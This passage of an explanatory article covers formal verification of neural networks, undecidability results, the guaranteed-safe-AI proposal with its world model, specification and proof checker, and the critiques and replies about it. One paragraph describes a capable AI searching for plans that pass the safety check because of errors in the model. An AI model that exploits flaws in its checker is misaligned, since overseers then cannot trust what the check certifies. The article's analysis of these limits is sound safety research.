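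Verification is harder when a network's output becomes its next input. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that a fixed network run this way can simulate any computer program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so none can decide for every such network whether it will eventually reach a given state. A Lyapunov function avoids this problem, but a suitable one may not exist or may be too hard to find.

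Verification can also become undecidable when inputs have unlimited size. Sälzer and Lange proved in 2022 that no algorithm can decide, for every graph neural network that classifies whole graphs, whether some graph produces a given kind of output. The question becomes decidable if the network classifies single nodes and each node has a limited number of neighbours. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found that the corresponding question is undecidable for idealised transformers that compute with exact numbers. With fixed-precision arithmetic it becomes decidable in the cases they studied, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

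These results rule out a method that works on every network, but they still allow a proof about a particular one. A deployed language model also has finite precision and a limit on text length, so in principle a program could try every input. In practice there are far too many to try. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten pieces.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

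Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs anyway. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a world model that describes mathematically how its actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

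VerSAILLE has this structure on a small scale. In its cruise control example, the world model is a set of equations for two cars, the specification is that they never collide, and the proof combines KeYmaera X with a check of the network. The proposal would extend this approach to systems in far more complicated settings.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this extension will fail. A proof applies to a model of the world, and no model is accurate enough for the threats people worry about most. To prove that a new DNA sequence can't harm anyone, for example, a verifier would need a reliable mathematical account of the human body. Measuring the body's starting state in enough detail would also be difficult. So would writing the specification, since "harm" is much harder to define than the stop sign in the earlier example.

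A capable system could make errors in the model more dangerous. If it searches many plans for one that passes the check and scores well, it may favour plans that do so because of a mistake in the model. The model's average error on ordinary plans would then be a poor guide to its error on the chosen plan.

Supporters reply that the specification doesn't have to capture all human values. A system that manages a power grid needs limits on voltages and flows, which engineers already write down. Supporters also argue that the world model can include uncertainty, as in the controllers that must tolerate any disturbance up to a given size, and that AI systems could draft models and proofs that are too long for people to write. People would then review the assumptions, and a small program would check each proof.

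A large network can also be used without being verified itself, if it proposes each plan together with a proof that the plan is safe and a separate program rejects any plan whose proof fails. Dovelos's check on electrical resistance similarly tests each answer and ignores the weights. This answers the objection about network size, but the guarantee then depends on the world model and the specification. The replies are therefore strongest for narrow tasks with well-understood physics. They are much weaker for an assistant that talks to people, because its effects depend on what those people believe and do.

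The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper" that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in specific applications. Tools such as Vehicle have improved, but they still handle only small networks and short mathematical conditions. No published system appears to combine a world model, a specification and a checked proof for a general-purpose language model.
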